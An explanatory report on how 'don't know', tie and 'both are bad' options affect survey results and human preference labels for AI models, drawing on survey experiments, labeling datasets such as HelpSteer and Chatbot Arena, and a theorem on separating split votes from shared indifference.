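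In *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021), Graham compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people answering "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the others were. If many people abstain on a question, those who do answer are probably less sure too. This suggests that in preference labeling, a developer could use the number of annotators who declined to pick a winner to estimate how sure the others were of their choice.

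Some of the respondents in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey had no opinion. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions with the conditions swapped, so people who had been able to choose "don't know" no longer could. One of these people wrote to complain that they had no idea what to answer about the estate tax, and called their new answer "forced and therefore invalid".

### Whose answers moved

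If people without opinions answer at random, leaving out "don't know" should move results toward 50–50. Across all eight issues, results moved about 1 percentage point in that direction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). On vaccine mandates they moved 3 points, the only statistically significant shift on a single issue. On the two tax questions, which had the most abstentions, results moved slightly away from 50–50, though these shifts could also be chance.

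The test is not very sensitive. On average, about 69% of those who gave an opinion were on the majority side, so the result would have moved by only about 3 points even if every would-be abstainer had picked a side at random. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of would-be abstainers did so.

The Dutch results were similar. Van de Maat found that the version of the questionnaire hardly changed the balance among people who gave an opinion. The majority changed only where the two sides were almost tied, as on cutting welfare benefits, where 51% agreed under forced choice and about 50% in the other versions. Van de Maat concluded that the missing opinions were missing at random, meaning that abstainers would have split about the same way as everyone else. But on an evenly split question, abstainers answering at random would produce the same result.

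Elkjær and Wlezien found larger shifts among the 18% of people who answered at most one of the five factual questions correctly. The table shows how that group's balance of opinion changed when "don't know" was available. A positive number means a move away from 50–50.

| Issue | Shift, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 | 0.019 |
| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | 7.2 | 0.012 |
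| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | No shift in the expected direction | |

The least informed respondents split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when the question had no "don't know" option. When the option was added, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. A pollster using the first version would report that this group was divided, even though those with an opinion were clearly against the tax. On all five issues with a shift, results for the best-informed respondents were nearly the same in both versions.

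This is the best evidence that a forced choice collects empty answers, but it has weaknesses. The researchers tested eight issues, and none of the p-values is low enough to pass a strict correction for that many tests, though three of the eight are below 0.05, which is more than chance would usually produce. Vaccine mandates are also a problem for the theory, because the full sample shifted most on that issue, but the least informed people showed no sign of a shift.

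The result for capital gains tax is harder to explain. The tax is technical and a fifth of people abstained on it, so the result should have resembled the one for the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people without an opinion may have used a rule of thumb, such as being for or against taxes in general, instead of guessing at random. Such answers need not move the balance of opinion toward 50–50, so they could not be detected from that balance.

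Abortion is the reverse case. It is among the most familiar issues in American politics, and 98% of people who answered were fairly or extremely sure, but the least informed group's answers still moved by 7 points. The question was about *Roe v. Wade*, and people can have a strong view on abortion without knowing what that case decided. A topic's familiarity is a poor guide when the question requires specific knowledge.

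Empty answers can also distort comparisons between groups. On infrastructure and abortion, removing "don't know" reversed whether the least or the best informed people appeared more supportive. A developer who compares the preferences of two groups of annotators could make the same mistake if one group knows less about the material and has to choose anyway.

### Is "don't know" a shortcut?

Response times offer another test, since satisficers should answer quickly. Van de Maat expected people to finish sooner when "don't know" was available. The average total time for the 14 questions was 181 seconds under forced choice, 183 with skipping allowed, 186 with "don't know" in the answer list, and 196 when the question text also mentioned it. She concluded that people were not using "don't know" to save effort.

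The times don't show that so clearly. The slowest version had more text to read, and an extra 10 seconds over 14 questions is less than one second per question. Without the extra text, the version with "don't know" was not significantly slower than forced choice. The figures are also averages over everyone, and about 86% of the answers in that version were opinions, so a small group could have clicked "don't know" very quickly without changing the average much.

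To test for satisficing, a researcher would need to know how long people spent on the questions where they chose "don't know". A labeling platform can record the time spent on every pair.

### Opinions that people prefer to keep quiet

Some people abstain even though they know what they think. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) studied a 1992 National Election Study question about whether the US government should ensure that Black and white children go to the same schools. The question began with a filter, and 35.3% of people gave no opinion. Of those who answered, 49.4% were in favor. Berinsky suspected that many opponents gave no opinion because they feared sounding racist.

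Berinsky tested this with two linked equations. One predicted whether a person would answer, using factors such as political knowledge and how often they discussed politics. The other predicted which side the person would take, using party, values and similar information. He then measured whether the two equations' errors were related. The correlation would be zero if abstaining had nothing to do with opinion, but he estimated it at 0.75. People who answered when they were predicted to abstain also tended to favor integration more than predicted, which implies that people who unexpectedly abstained favored it less than predicted.

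After correcting for this, Berinsky estimated true support at 35.9%, which implies that only about 11% of those who abstained were in favor. That figure is very low, and it depends on assumptions about the errors that nobody can check against the abstainers' real views.

Berinsky therefore tested the method on an election whose result was known. In a poll just before the 1989 election for mayor of New York City, David Dinkins, who was Black, had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates, with 14% of voters undecided. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. If nobody else changed their mind and everyone voted, about four in five undecided voters must have chosen Rudolph Giuliani, the white candidate, compared with 43.6% of those who had named one of the two candidates. One election is limited support for a method, and some people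 may have changed their minds or lied about supporting Dinkins.

Unlike satisficers, these people had already thought through their answers. Dropping those answers changed the result because they disagreed with the people who gave an opinion. Berinsky calls this "exclusion bias" in his book *Silent Voices* (2004). A poll leaves out the preferences of people who answer "don't know", and these can differ from the preferences it reports.

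Differences in political knowledge add to the bias that embarrassment causes. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, people who know less about politics choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do respond. Well-informed people also tend to be richer, so polls can overstate how conservative the public is on economic questions. Forcing everyone to answer would not fully solve this, because random answers from poorer people would cancel out, leaving their interests unrepresented.

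### When each effect dominates

A "don't know" option mostly suppresses real answers when informed people are asked a familiar question. They have an opinion or can easily form one, and their results hardly change when the option is removed, so including it reduces the number of answers with little or no improvement. When people lack the knowledge a question requires, the option mostly removes empty answers, as it did for the least informed people on the estate tax. Between these cases, it does some of both. The option can also hide firm opinions, even on familiar questions, when an honest answer might be embarrassing.

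Paid response comparison resembles, in several ways, the cases where the option suppresses real answers. Both responses are on the screen, so annotators can form a preference by reading them, even if they had none before. Annotators may judge hundreds of pairs in a day, and abstention in the telephone survey was highest late in the interview. If they earn a fixed amount per pair, they can raise their hourly pay by skipping pairs quickly. They also work without an interviewer listening, which made people more likely to choose "no opinion".

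In other ways, preference labeling resembles the estate tax question, because many responses contain claims about law, medicine or code that annotators cannot check. Without a "cannot compare" button, they would have to guess or use a shortcut, such as choosing the more confident-sounding response.

Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents are the closest match to annotators, since they were paid, worked online and had no interviewer. Their behavior suggests that a labeling tool whose only way to abstain is skipping will record very few missing preferences, even if there are many. But the survey questions had opposite answers, "support" and "oppose", whereas two AI responses can be almost identical. An annotator who abstains on such a pair may have read both carefully and found neither better. We can learn little about this case from the survey experiments, because few people find supporting a tax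 and opposing it equally good.

Embarrassment probably matters less online. Van de Maat notes that people in web surveys are less inclined to give socially acceptable answers. But annotators may still worry about how the company checking their work will judge them for preferring a rude joke or a politically one-sided response. If those who like such responses click "no preference" and those who dislike them choose the other response, the dataset will overstate how common the dislike is.

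How a developer should handle abstentions also depends on what the labels are for. Losing the answers of people who don't know the law improves the data if the question is which of two legal explanations is correct. But if the question is which explanation is easier to follow, those people's answers matter most, and an option that encourages them to abstain will produce a model that writes for lawyers.

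## Which options do AI labeling tools and datasets offer, and how often are they used?

AI labeling projects have no standard design for no-opinion options, unlike the survey experiments, which compared versions of a question that differed mainly in the "don't know" option. Some interfaces accept only "A" or "B", some add a tie, and others let annotators reject both responses but not call them equal. Annotators often use these options when they have them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, voters pick no winner more than a third of the time. But many projects publish only the labels that remain after filtering, so readers can't tell how often annotators declined to choose.

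### The wording of the options

*IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of comparisons in Indonesian, gives a model annotator a forced choice. Its prompt requires the final answer to be "Respon 1" or "Respon 2".

Some labeling software lets whoever sets up the project decide whether to offer a no-preference option. *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, a guide to Potato, a program for building labeling interfaces, covers two designs. In the default design, annotators click on one of two tiles, and a "No preference" button appears only if the project's designer turns it on. The other design is a slider from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "Equal" in the middle. In the guide's example, the slider starts at "Equal", so an annotator who does nothing will record a tie if the software accepts an untouched slider.

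Several recent datasets have a single tie option. Annotators for *MER 2026* (2026) watched a video and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it, or called a tie. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the same three answers for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. MultiPref also allows a tie, but annotators who prefer one response report whether it is significantly or only slightly better (*Diverging Preferences*).

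Arena's visitors can choose "tie" or "both are bad". LMArena says the second option is for when both responses "aren't up to your standards".

Annotators for NVIDIA's two HelpSteer preference datasets, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), could prefer either response at one of three strengths or choose a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". They could not mark a tie.

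| Interface | Options that name a winner | Options that name none | How often annotators named none |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IndoPref*, model annotator | "Respon 1", "Respon 2" | None | Never, by design |
| Potato, tiles | A, B | "No preference", if switched on | Varies by project |
| Potato, slider | Toward "A is much better" or "B is much better" | "Equal" | Varies by project |
| *MER 2026* | Either description | Tie | 1 of the 380 samples with consensus |
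| MultiPref, as reported in *ResponseRank* | Significantly better, slightly better | Tie | 26.3% |
| Arena, 2023–24 | A is better, B is better | Tie, both are bad | 18.7% tie, about 17% both bad |
| Audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | A, B | "Tie", "Both bad / cannot judge" | 36.5% tie, 8.3% both bad or cannot judge |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | "Slightly better", "better", "much better" | "Neither response is valid", or skipping the task | No separate figures |

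Earlier projects varied in the same way. Christiano and colleagues allowed both ties and abstentions in 2017, while Anthropic's and Meta's early scales required annotators to pick a winner. NVIDIA's researchers say Anthropic and Meta inspired them to leave out the tie.

### A scale with no middle

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out "equally good" to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences. Their annotators also scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same score, the combined label still favored one 45.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that a direct comparison can reveal differences that don't appear in the scores.

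Some of that 45.5% could be guesses that look like consistent preferences. Each pair had three to five annotators, and the researchers kept the three most similar answers. If every annotator picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, the three kept answers would all match 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples and over 6,400 annotators. Under its published guidelines, annotators who find two responses tied should mark the shorter one as "slightly better", or use their own judgment if the responses are also the same length.

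The resulting label looks the same as a real slight preference. Checking for inconsistency won't reveal it either, because everyone who follows the rule gives the same answer. If all the annotators consider a pair tied, the dataset may record that they all prefer the shorter response. NVIDIA may be happy with this, since a shorter response of equal quality saves the reader time, but the label then reflects the company's preference for brevity rather than the annotators'.

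The guidelines reserve "Neither response is valid" for "egregious issues", where the responses are so bad that there is no point in picking a winner. Both must score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and mistakes alone are not enough. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets those right but names England. The annotator should prefer the first because it answers the main question correctly.

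The boundary is less clear when both responses get the main question wrong. Under one rule, annotators should choose "Neither response is valid" if neither follows the instructions or answers correctly. Under another, they should choose "better" if one response is misleading and the other is completely wrong, so two careful annotators could apply different rules to the same pair.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe a filter that removes a pair from the dataset if even one annotator chooses "Neither response is valid", but they don't report how many pairs it removed. If each annotator independently chose that option for 3% of pairs, the filter would remove about 9% of pairs with three annotators per pair and 14% with five.

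Annotators can also flag and skip a task if it involves personal data, a request for unsafe content, a question about events after July 2024, or a request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They can do the same if it requires coding skills or a language outside their assignment. An annotator who received the question about lending savings to an unreliable brother should therefore flag it as a request for financial advice, whatever she thought of the two responses.

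None of the flags means "I can't tell which is better". Annotators may look up facts with a search engine, which helps them judge some pairs they otherwise couldn't. If they still don't know, they have to choose one.

The only published figure on skipping comes from the earlier dataset. Under 10% of its samples had fewer than three usable answers, because annotators had skipped the task or found both responses invalid. This figure counts samples rather than individual answers, and it doesn't separate skipped tasks from invalid responses.

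### Arena's "both are bad" votes

On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, read responses from two models and vote before learning the models' names. The site added its "both are bad" button on April 29, 2023, within a week of the first votes in its public log. Until then, a visitor who disliked both responses could only call a tie or pick a winner.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how people used these buttons between May 2023 and August 2024. They analyzed 1.26 million votes on fixed model versions to see whether people judged the same two models differently over time.

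For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both years, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Among the 2024 votes for a winner, the stronger model won as often as before.

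Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each voter has a minimum standard. Suppose a voter gives response A 3 points and response B 5. If her standard is 4, she votes for B. If her standard rises to 6, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks B is better. The button lets her report dissatisfaction, but her vote no longer shows which response she prefers.

The researchers conclude that people became pickier as they got used to better AI. The rise also appears across votes from the same person, at 1.90 points a month. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023.

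Neither result is conclusive. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. It also contains no prompts, so the researchers controlled for difficulty using tags such as "complexity" and "problem solving". People may have started to ask harder questions within each category. But the rise also appeared on easy English prompts, so harder questions are unlikely to explain all of it.

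The share of "both are bad" votes is a poor measure of model progress. Across the whole site, it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

### When one label covers several meanings

The fourth option on the audit form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* is a single button for "Both bad / cannot judge". Annotators used the form to compare answers to reasoning questions and were shown the correct answer. They chose the fourth option for 124 of 1,500 pairs.

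Annotators used the option 124 times, all in the 1,000 pairs where they compared one response with another. In the other 500, they compared sets of responses from two systems. These larger comparisons look harder, so if annotators had usually meant "cannot judge" by the option, they should have used it at least as often there.

The audit allows a better check because a computer program had marked the same responses right or wrong. If the fourth option is counted as a tie, the program and the annotators disagreed on 16 of the 1,000 single comparisons. Therefore, at least 108 of the 124 clicks on the fourth option were for pairs where the program gave both responses the same mark. Most of these annotators probably meant that both answers were wrong.

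This check worked only because the questions had correct answers. If the annotators had been comparing poems or advice about a family quarrel, nobody could have worked out what they meant. Two buttons would have avoided the problem. The form did let annotators add a confidence score and a note on unclear cases, but the researchers used the notes only for quality control.

Software can also merge different answers when it stores them. Potato's standard output records a click on "No preference" as "tie". The designer can change the button's label, but the guide shows only one stored value for it, so clicks on a button relabeled "Can't tell" might still appear as ties in the file.

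Arena recorded "tie" and "both are bad" separately but gave them the same value in its early ratings. In *Human level representation?*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user ehalit, a reply quotes code that counts either vote as half a win for each model. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) similarly counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties. This makes sense for ranking models against each other, but the result doesn't distinguish two excellent responses from two useless ones.

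HelpSteer3-Preference also blurs the distinction between rejecting both responses and rating them equally bad. Annotators who choose "Neither response is valid" must begin their written explanation by stating that one response "is as unhelpful as" the other, even if they think one is worse.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

In the table, MultiPref's annotators called ties 26.3% of the time and Arena's visitors 18.7%, but this doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators were more indecisive. Some of Arena's visitors may have chosen "both are bad" where MultiPref's annotators could only choose "tie". The two groups also judged different pairs.

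Suppose annotators call a tie in 30% of comparisons between similar models and 10% of comparisons between dissimilar ones. If 80% of a dataset's pairs come from similar models, 26% of its labels will be ties. If only 20% do, 14% will be ties, even though the annotators and the labeling options are the same.

Projects select pairs in ways that can raise or lower the share of ties. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site showed visitors more pairs of models with similar performance, because those are the hardest to rank and need the most votes. This should raise the share of ties.

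Boubdir and colleagues wanted to rank models with fewer human judgments, so they tried to put the response pairs most likely to produce a winner first. For each prompt, they measured how much the two models differed in the probabilities they gave to the words in their own responses, then sorted the prompts from the largest difference to the smallest.

In a comparison of two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, the top fifth of the sorted list had 55% fewer ties than a random selection, so a project that labeled only this part would report a much lower tie rate. The method cut ties by only 22% for two sizes of another model, Dolly, and slightly increased them when Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly. These are small, early models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the effect of choosing pairs this way does not depend on the models' age.

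Boubdir and colleagues report fewer ties between models from different families and attribute this to larger differences in their responses. Their definition of a tie may be part of the reason. They averaged several annotators' votes and counted the result as a tie if the gap was within a threshold, which was 0.2 for models in the same family and 0.1 for models from different families. A gap of 0.15 would therefore be a tie between models in the same family but a win between models from different families.

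Selecting prompts in this way also leaves out many on which the models perform equally well or equally badly, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer needs those prompts to find out where two models are interchangeable.

Filtering after annotation can hide ties even more thoroughly. For *MER 2026*, three annotators judged each of 1,000 samples, and the researchers kept only the 380 with a consensus. They then removed the only tie among these as ambiguous. Individual annotators may have called ties much more often. If a consensus required all three to agree, and each independently called a tie 10% of the time, they would all do so on only one sample in 1,000. Jin and colleagues kept tied pairs in their dataset but discarded 15% of the remaining items because the annotators' preferences conflicted, so the tie rate in the final dataset differs from the rate at which annotators chose "tie".

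Some ties come from an algorithm rather than an annotator. In *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), people compared Chinese responses three at a time. When their answers formed a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an algorithm gave all three the same rank. One part of the benchmark has 1,146 prompts with five responses each, which makes 11,460 possible pairs, but only 7,838 have a winner. The remaining 32% doesn't measure how often annotators found two responses equal, because contradictory answers can also produce equal ranks.

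In UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4 as the annotator, a tie means that two responses received the same score. *TODO* (2024) reports a tie rate of 17.0%. That rate depends partly on the scoring scale, because two responses are more likely to share a score out of 5 than a score out of 100. The same paper reports that 29.4% of samples in an early release of Arena conversations are ties. This falls between the later data's 18.7% for "tie" alone and 36% for "tie" and "both are bad" together, so the early and later figures can't be compared without knowing which votes each one counts.

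The same options can produce different patterns of labels in different parts of one project. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the combined labels for general, science and coding tasks cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those for multilingual tasks cluster around zero. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, so a combined label near zero means that their answers nearly canceled out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the company that managed the annotators for the other three kinds of task may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection.

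Neither reason fits all the data. HelpSteer2-Preference's labels also cluster around zero, but its annotators came from the company that handled the coding tasks. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, yet the coding labels don't cluster around zero. The models that wrote the responses and the difficulty of the tasks also varied, so the labels alone can't show how much of the pattern comes from the annotators' training and how much from the closeness of the responses.

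## Can a split vote be told apart from shared indifference?

Suppose 1,000 annotators have to choose between two responses, and 500 choose each one. Everyone may have a preference that could easily change by tomorrow. Or two camps of 500 may each choose the same response every time. Or nobody may have a preference, and they all picked at random because the interface offered no other answer.

A split vote and shared indifference call for different things from the developer. Two camps may need different answers, for example, but if nobody has a preference, either response will do.

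Saravanan and colleagues worked out which kinds of labels can separate disagreement from shared indifference. Forced choices alone can't separate them, however many people vote. Asking the same people again measures lasting disagreement, and a no-opinion option measures how many people have no preference, but both measurements depend on assumptions about how annotators behave.

### Three quantities behind one vote

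In their model, an answer counts as +1 if the annotator prefers A, −1 if she prefers B, and 0 if she has no preference. If she were asked about the same pair many times, her average answer would be +1 if she always preferred A, and 0.2 if she preferred A 60% of the time and B the rest. It would be 0 if she never had a preference, but also if she preferred A half the time and B half the time.

Three quantities then describe the whole group:

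- Average direction (μ) is the mean of all the annotators' averages.
- Persistent disagreement (τ) is the variance of those averages from one annotator to another. It is 0 if everyone has the same average, and 1 if two equal camps always take opposite sides.
- The no-preference share (α) is the proportion of answers that would name no winner if the interface allowed it.

If people without a preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose, the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices therefore determine the average direction and leave the other two open. Any values are possible as long as

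α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

After an even vote, μ is 0, so persistent disagreement and the no-preference share can each be anything from 0 to 1 if they add up to no more than 1. The three groups of 1,000 annotators are the extreme cases:

| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement (τ) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No-preference share (α) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
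| Forced vote | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same person switches when asked again | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who choose a no-opinion option | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When a forced-choice vote splits 50–50, collecting more votes doesn't show whether people disagree or have no preference, because it only makes the estimate of 50% more precise. Any test that uses forced choices alone to tell a divided group from an indifferent one must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The problem is smaller when the vote is lopsided. After a 90–10 vote, at most 20% of the answers can come from people without a preference, assuming they pick each option equally often.

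### A worked case

Suppose 50% of annotators firmly prefer A of the two responses about lending savings to an unreliable brother, 30% firmly prefer B and 20% have no preference. The average direction is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Under a forced choice, the 20% split evenly, so A wins by 60 to 40.

Two annotators chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the developer asks one annotator twice, only the 20% without a preference can switch, and they do so half the time, so 10% of repeated answers differ. Saravanan and colleagues showed that

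disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

Here the difference is 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38, so persistent disagreement is 0.76. The definition gives the same number, because 80% of annotators average +1 or −1 and the rest average 0, so the variance of these averages is 0.8 − 0.2² = 0.76.

The rule works because two answers from the same person both reflect that person's lasting preference, while answers from two strangers have only the group's average in common. If people disagree with themselves less often than with strangers, the difference must come from something stable about each person.

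Other populations would also produce a 60–40 vote:

| Population | Forced vote | Vote with a no-opinion option (A, B, neither) | Switch when asked again under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% firmly for A, 30% firmly for B, 20% with no preference | 60–40 | 50, 30, 20 | 10% |
| The same camps, but the other 20% waver | 60–40 | 60, 40, 0 | 10% |
| Everyone varies: A half the time, B 30%, no preference 20% | 60–40 | 50, 30, 20 | 48% |
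| Everyone wavers, preferring A 60% of the time | 60–40 | 60, 40, 0 | 48% |

A developer needs both repeated labels and a no-opinion option to identify the population. Repeated labels separate the top two rows from the bottom two, but don't distinguish people who waver from people with no preference. The no-opinion option separates those two groups, but doesn't show whether the same people would choose A next time.

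In Converse's interviews, about 35% of people switched sides, so the rule gives a persistent disagreement of 0.30 if opinion was evenly divided. Persistent disagreement measures only the total lasting difference, so the figure is the same whether a few people had firm views and the rest answered at random, or everyone had a weaker leaning.

### How many labels this takes

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators and 360 simulated pairs. A third of the pairs had mostly noisy disagreement, a third had a lot of persistent disagreement, and a third had a large no-preference share. The forced votes looked alike in all three groups, so a rule that used only those votes labeled every pair as noise and was right a third of the time. Adding repeats identified the pairs with persistent disagreement but confused noise with missing preferences. Adding only the no-opinion option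 identified the missing preferences but confused noise with persistent disagreement. Only the combination of repeats and a no-opinion option reliably identified all three groups.

Each simulated pair had 512 forced choices, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 answers with the option available. MultiPref has only four annotators per pair, too few to apply the method to individual pairs, but a developer could still apply it to averages. If some annotators judge the same thousand pairs twice, the average gap between the two kinds of disagreement gives the average persistent disagreement, though it won't show which pairs are responsible.

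The method also assumes that only a lasting preference links an annotator's two answers. If she remembers her earlier choice and repeats it to seem consistent, an arbitrary choice will look like a firm preference. If she has changed her mind for good, her answers will differ and she will seem to be wavering, even though her preference is firm.

In a small study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the other 32% were all reversals, persistent disagreement would be at most 0.36, because two different people can't be expected to disagree more than half the time. Finding the actual value would require knowing how often different people disagreed about those pairs.

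Some of the 32% may not have been reversals, since the scale included "about the same". People were least consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better". The researchers found these answers so unreliable that they tested models only on the "much better" ones. An interface without a tie option would probably collect even more "slightly better" answers.

### What if the coin isn't fair?

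People without a preference may not choose at random. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, tell annotators to mark the shorter of two tied responses as slightly better. Suppose B is the shorter response in the worked case and the 20% without a preference all choose it. The vote is 50–50, although more people prefer A than B. Nobody switches when asked again, so the rule gives a persistent disagreement of 1. The developer would conclude that everyone has a firm preference and that people are evenly split between A and B.

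In general, the share of votes for A is (1 + μ + cα)/2, where c runs from −1, if everyone without a preference picks B, to +1, if they all pick A. If the developer doesn't know c, even the average direction is uncertain. For example, a vote could split 50–50 because half the group prefers A and everyone else has no preference but picks B out of habit. Saravanan and colleagues assumed that people without a preference flip a fair coin because this is the most favorable case for forced choice, so their negative result is even stronger when the coin is biased. However, their method for measuring persistent disagreement from forced choices works only if the coin is fair and the flips are independent.

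With a no-opinion option, people without a preference would no longer have to pick a side. This would avoid the problem as long as adding the option didn't change anyone else's answer.

### Testing both assumptions on a survey

Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, in which a random half of the sample could answer "don't know", provides a test with real people. Across the eight policy questions, support for the policies averaged 67.3% without the option. With it, 58.8% of the whole group expressed support and 14.9% gave no opinion. We can use the second group to predict what the first should look like:

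| How would-be abstainers answer when "don't know" is missing | Predicted support |
|---|---|
| They flip a fair coin | 58.8 + 14.9/2 = 66.3% |
| They lean the same way as everyone else | 58.8/0.851 = 69.1% |
| Actual result | 67.3% |

The result is closer to the coin-flipping prediction. Taken literally, it implies that about 63% of would-be abstainers chose at random and the rest leaned the same way as everyone else.

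But the 69.1% is too high because it pools questions with very different abstention rates. "Don't know" was the most common answer on the estate tax, so each side had less than 38.5% of the sample, or less than 63% of those with an opinion. Dropping abstainers removes many answers to this closely divided question but few to the lopsided ones, which raises the pooled average even if nobody's opinion differs.

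Elkjær and Wlezien avoided this problem by comparing the two groups on each question. Offering "don't know" moved results away from 50–50 by only about 1 point on average. That puts the prediction for people who lean like everyone else near 68.3% rather than 69.1%, so the actual 67.3% is about halfway between the two predictions.

That pooled shift was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3 to 2.3 points). If every would-be abstainer had flipped a coin, the shift would have been about 2 points, and if none had, it would have been zero. Both values are inside the interval, so the pooled result can't rule out either possibility.

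The researchers estimate that, on average, 37% of would-be abstainers answered at random, but the share ranged from 73% among the people least informed about politics to 4% among the best informed. Treating answers as fair coin flips may therefore be reasonable for annotators who can't follow the material, but not for those who can. The estimate assumes that the other would-be abstainers had a preference and leaned the same way as people who answered. Berinsky's work on school integration suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong when the question is sensitive.

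### When the option attracts people with a preference

If the 37% estimate is right, about 5.5% of the whole sample had no preference, but 14.9% gave no opinion when they could choose "don't know". A developer who used the option to measure the share of people with no preference would overstate it almost threefold. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the option reveals this share, but only if people choose it whenever they have no preference and at no other time.

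The survey can't test the two assumptions separately, because two explanations for support above the coin-flipping prediction produce the same totals. People without an opinion may lean one way when forced to choose, or people with an opinion may choose "don't know" to save effort.

A developer could check whether an annotator's "no preference" answers reflect real indifference by later asking her twice to pick a winner from each of those pairs. If she chose at random, she would contradict herself half the time. If she had a preference but had skipped the work of choosing, she would mostly give the same answer, but so would someone with a habit such as picking the shorter response. Mixing in pairs with the lengths reversed would help expose the habit.

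Saravanan and colleagues showed that offering the no-opinion option on both occasions reveals whether the same people abstain each time, and whether people who often abstain tend to favor one response when they do choose. If frequent abstainers do favor one response, the developer can't assume that the missing answers would have split like the rest.

Using a single button for ties and incomparable pairs also causes a problem for Saravanan and colleagues' decision rule, which is to ask for more information whenever the no-preference share is high. That makes sense when people can't compare the responses, but would waste money when everyone finds them equally good.

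### Split votes in real preference data

*Diverging Preferences*, which came before the theorem, used real annotators' individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. It counted a pair as "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were diverging.

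These percentages don't show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Suppose there were no camps and all four annotators preferred the same response in every pair, but each chose the other one by mistake 12% of the time. At least one would still dissent on about 40% of pairs. Neither dataset is reported to include repeated judgments, so the rule for separating the two kinds of disagreement can't be applied to these figures.

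The researchers instead read examples and recorded likely causes. In MultiPref, 38% of the examined disagreements involved the length or detail of the responses, 20% involved an unclear request and 14% involved errors in a response. Some examples could have several causes. The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from personal taste rather than annotator mistakes. That is plausible because people differ in how much detail they want. But when responses differ in length, the same person could also choose the longer one on one day and the shorter one on another.

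Their experiments with reward models are more conclusive. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once using only the majority's choice for each pair and once using every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so no figure can be below 50%.

| Type of test pair | Pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
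|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The models favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed on which was better. The models' preference was weaker when annotators agreed on a tie, so they partly distinguished shared indifference from a split vote.

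Majority labels explain some of this, because they record a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote in the same way. Training on every label keeps the dissent, but it lowered the models' confidence on all types of pair, and no further on divided pairs than on agreed ones. Forced choices can reveal the difference between a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote, because their average directions differ, but the models didn't learn this difference. Their failure is therefore separate from the limit that Saravanan and colleagues proved. One possible reason for it is that the two responses in a divided pair often differ in obvious ways, such as length, while tied responses are more alike. A model that has learned to reward detail would then give the two responses in a divided pair very different scores.

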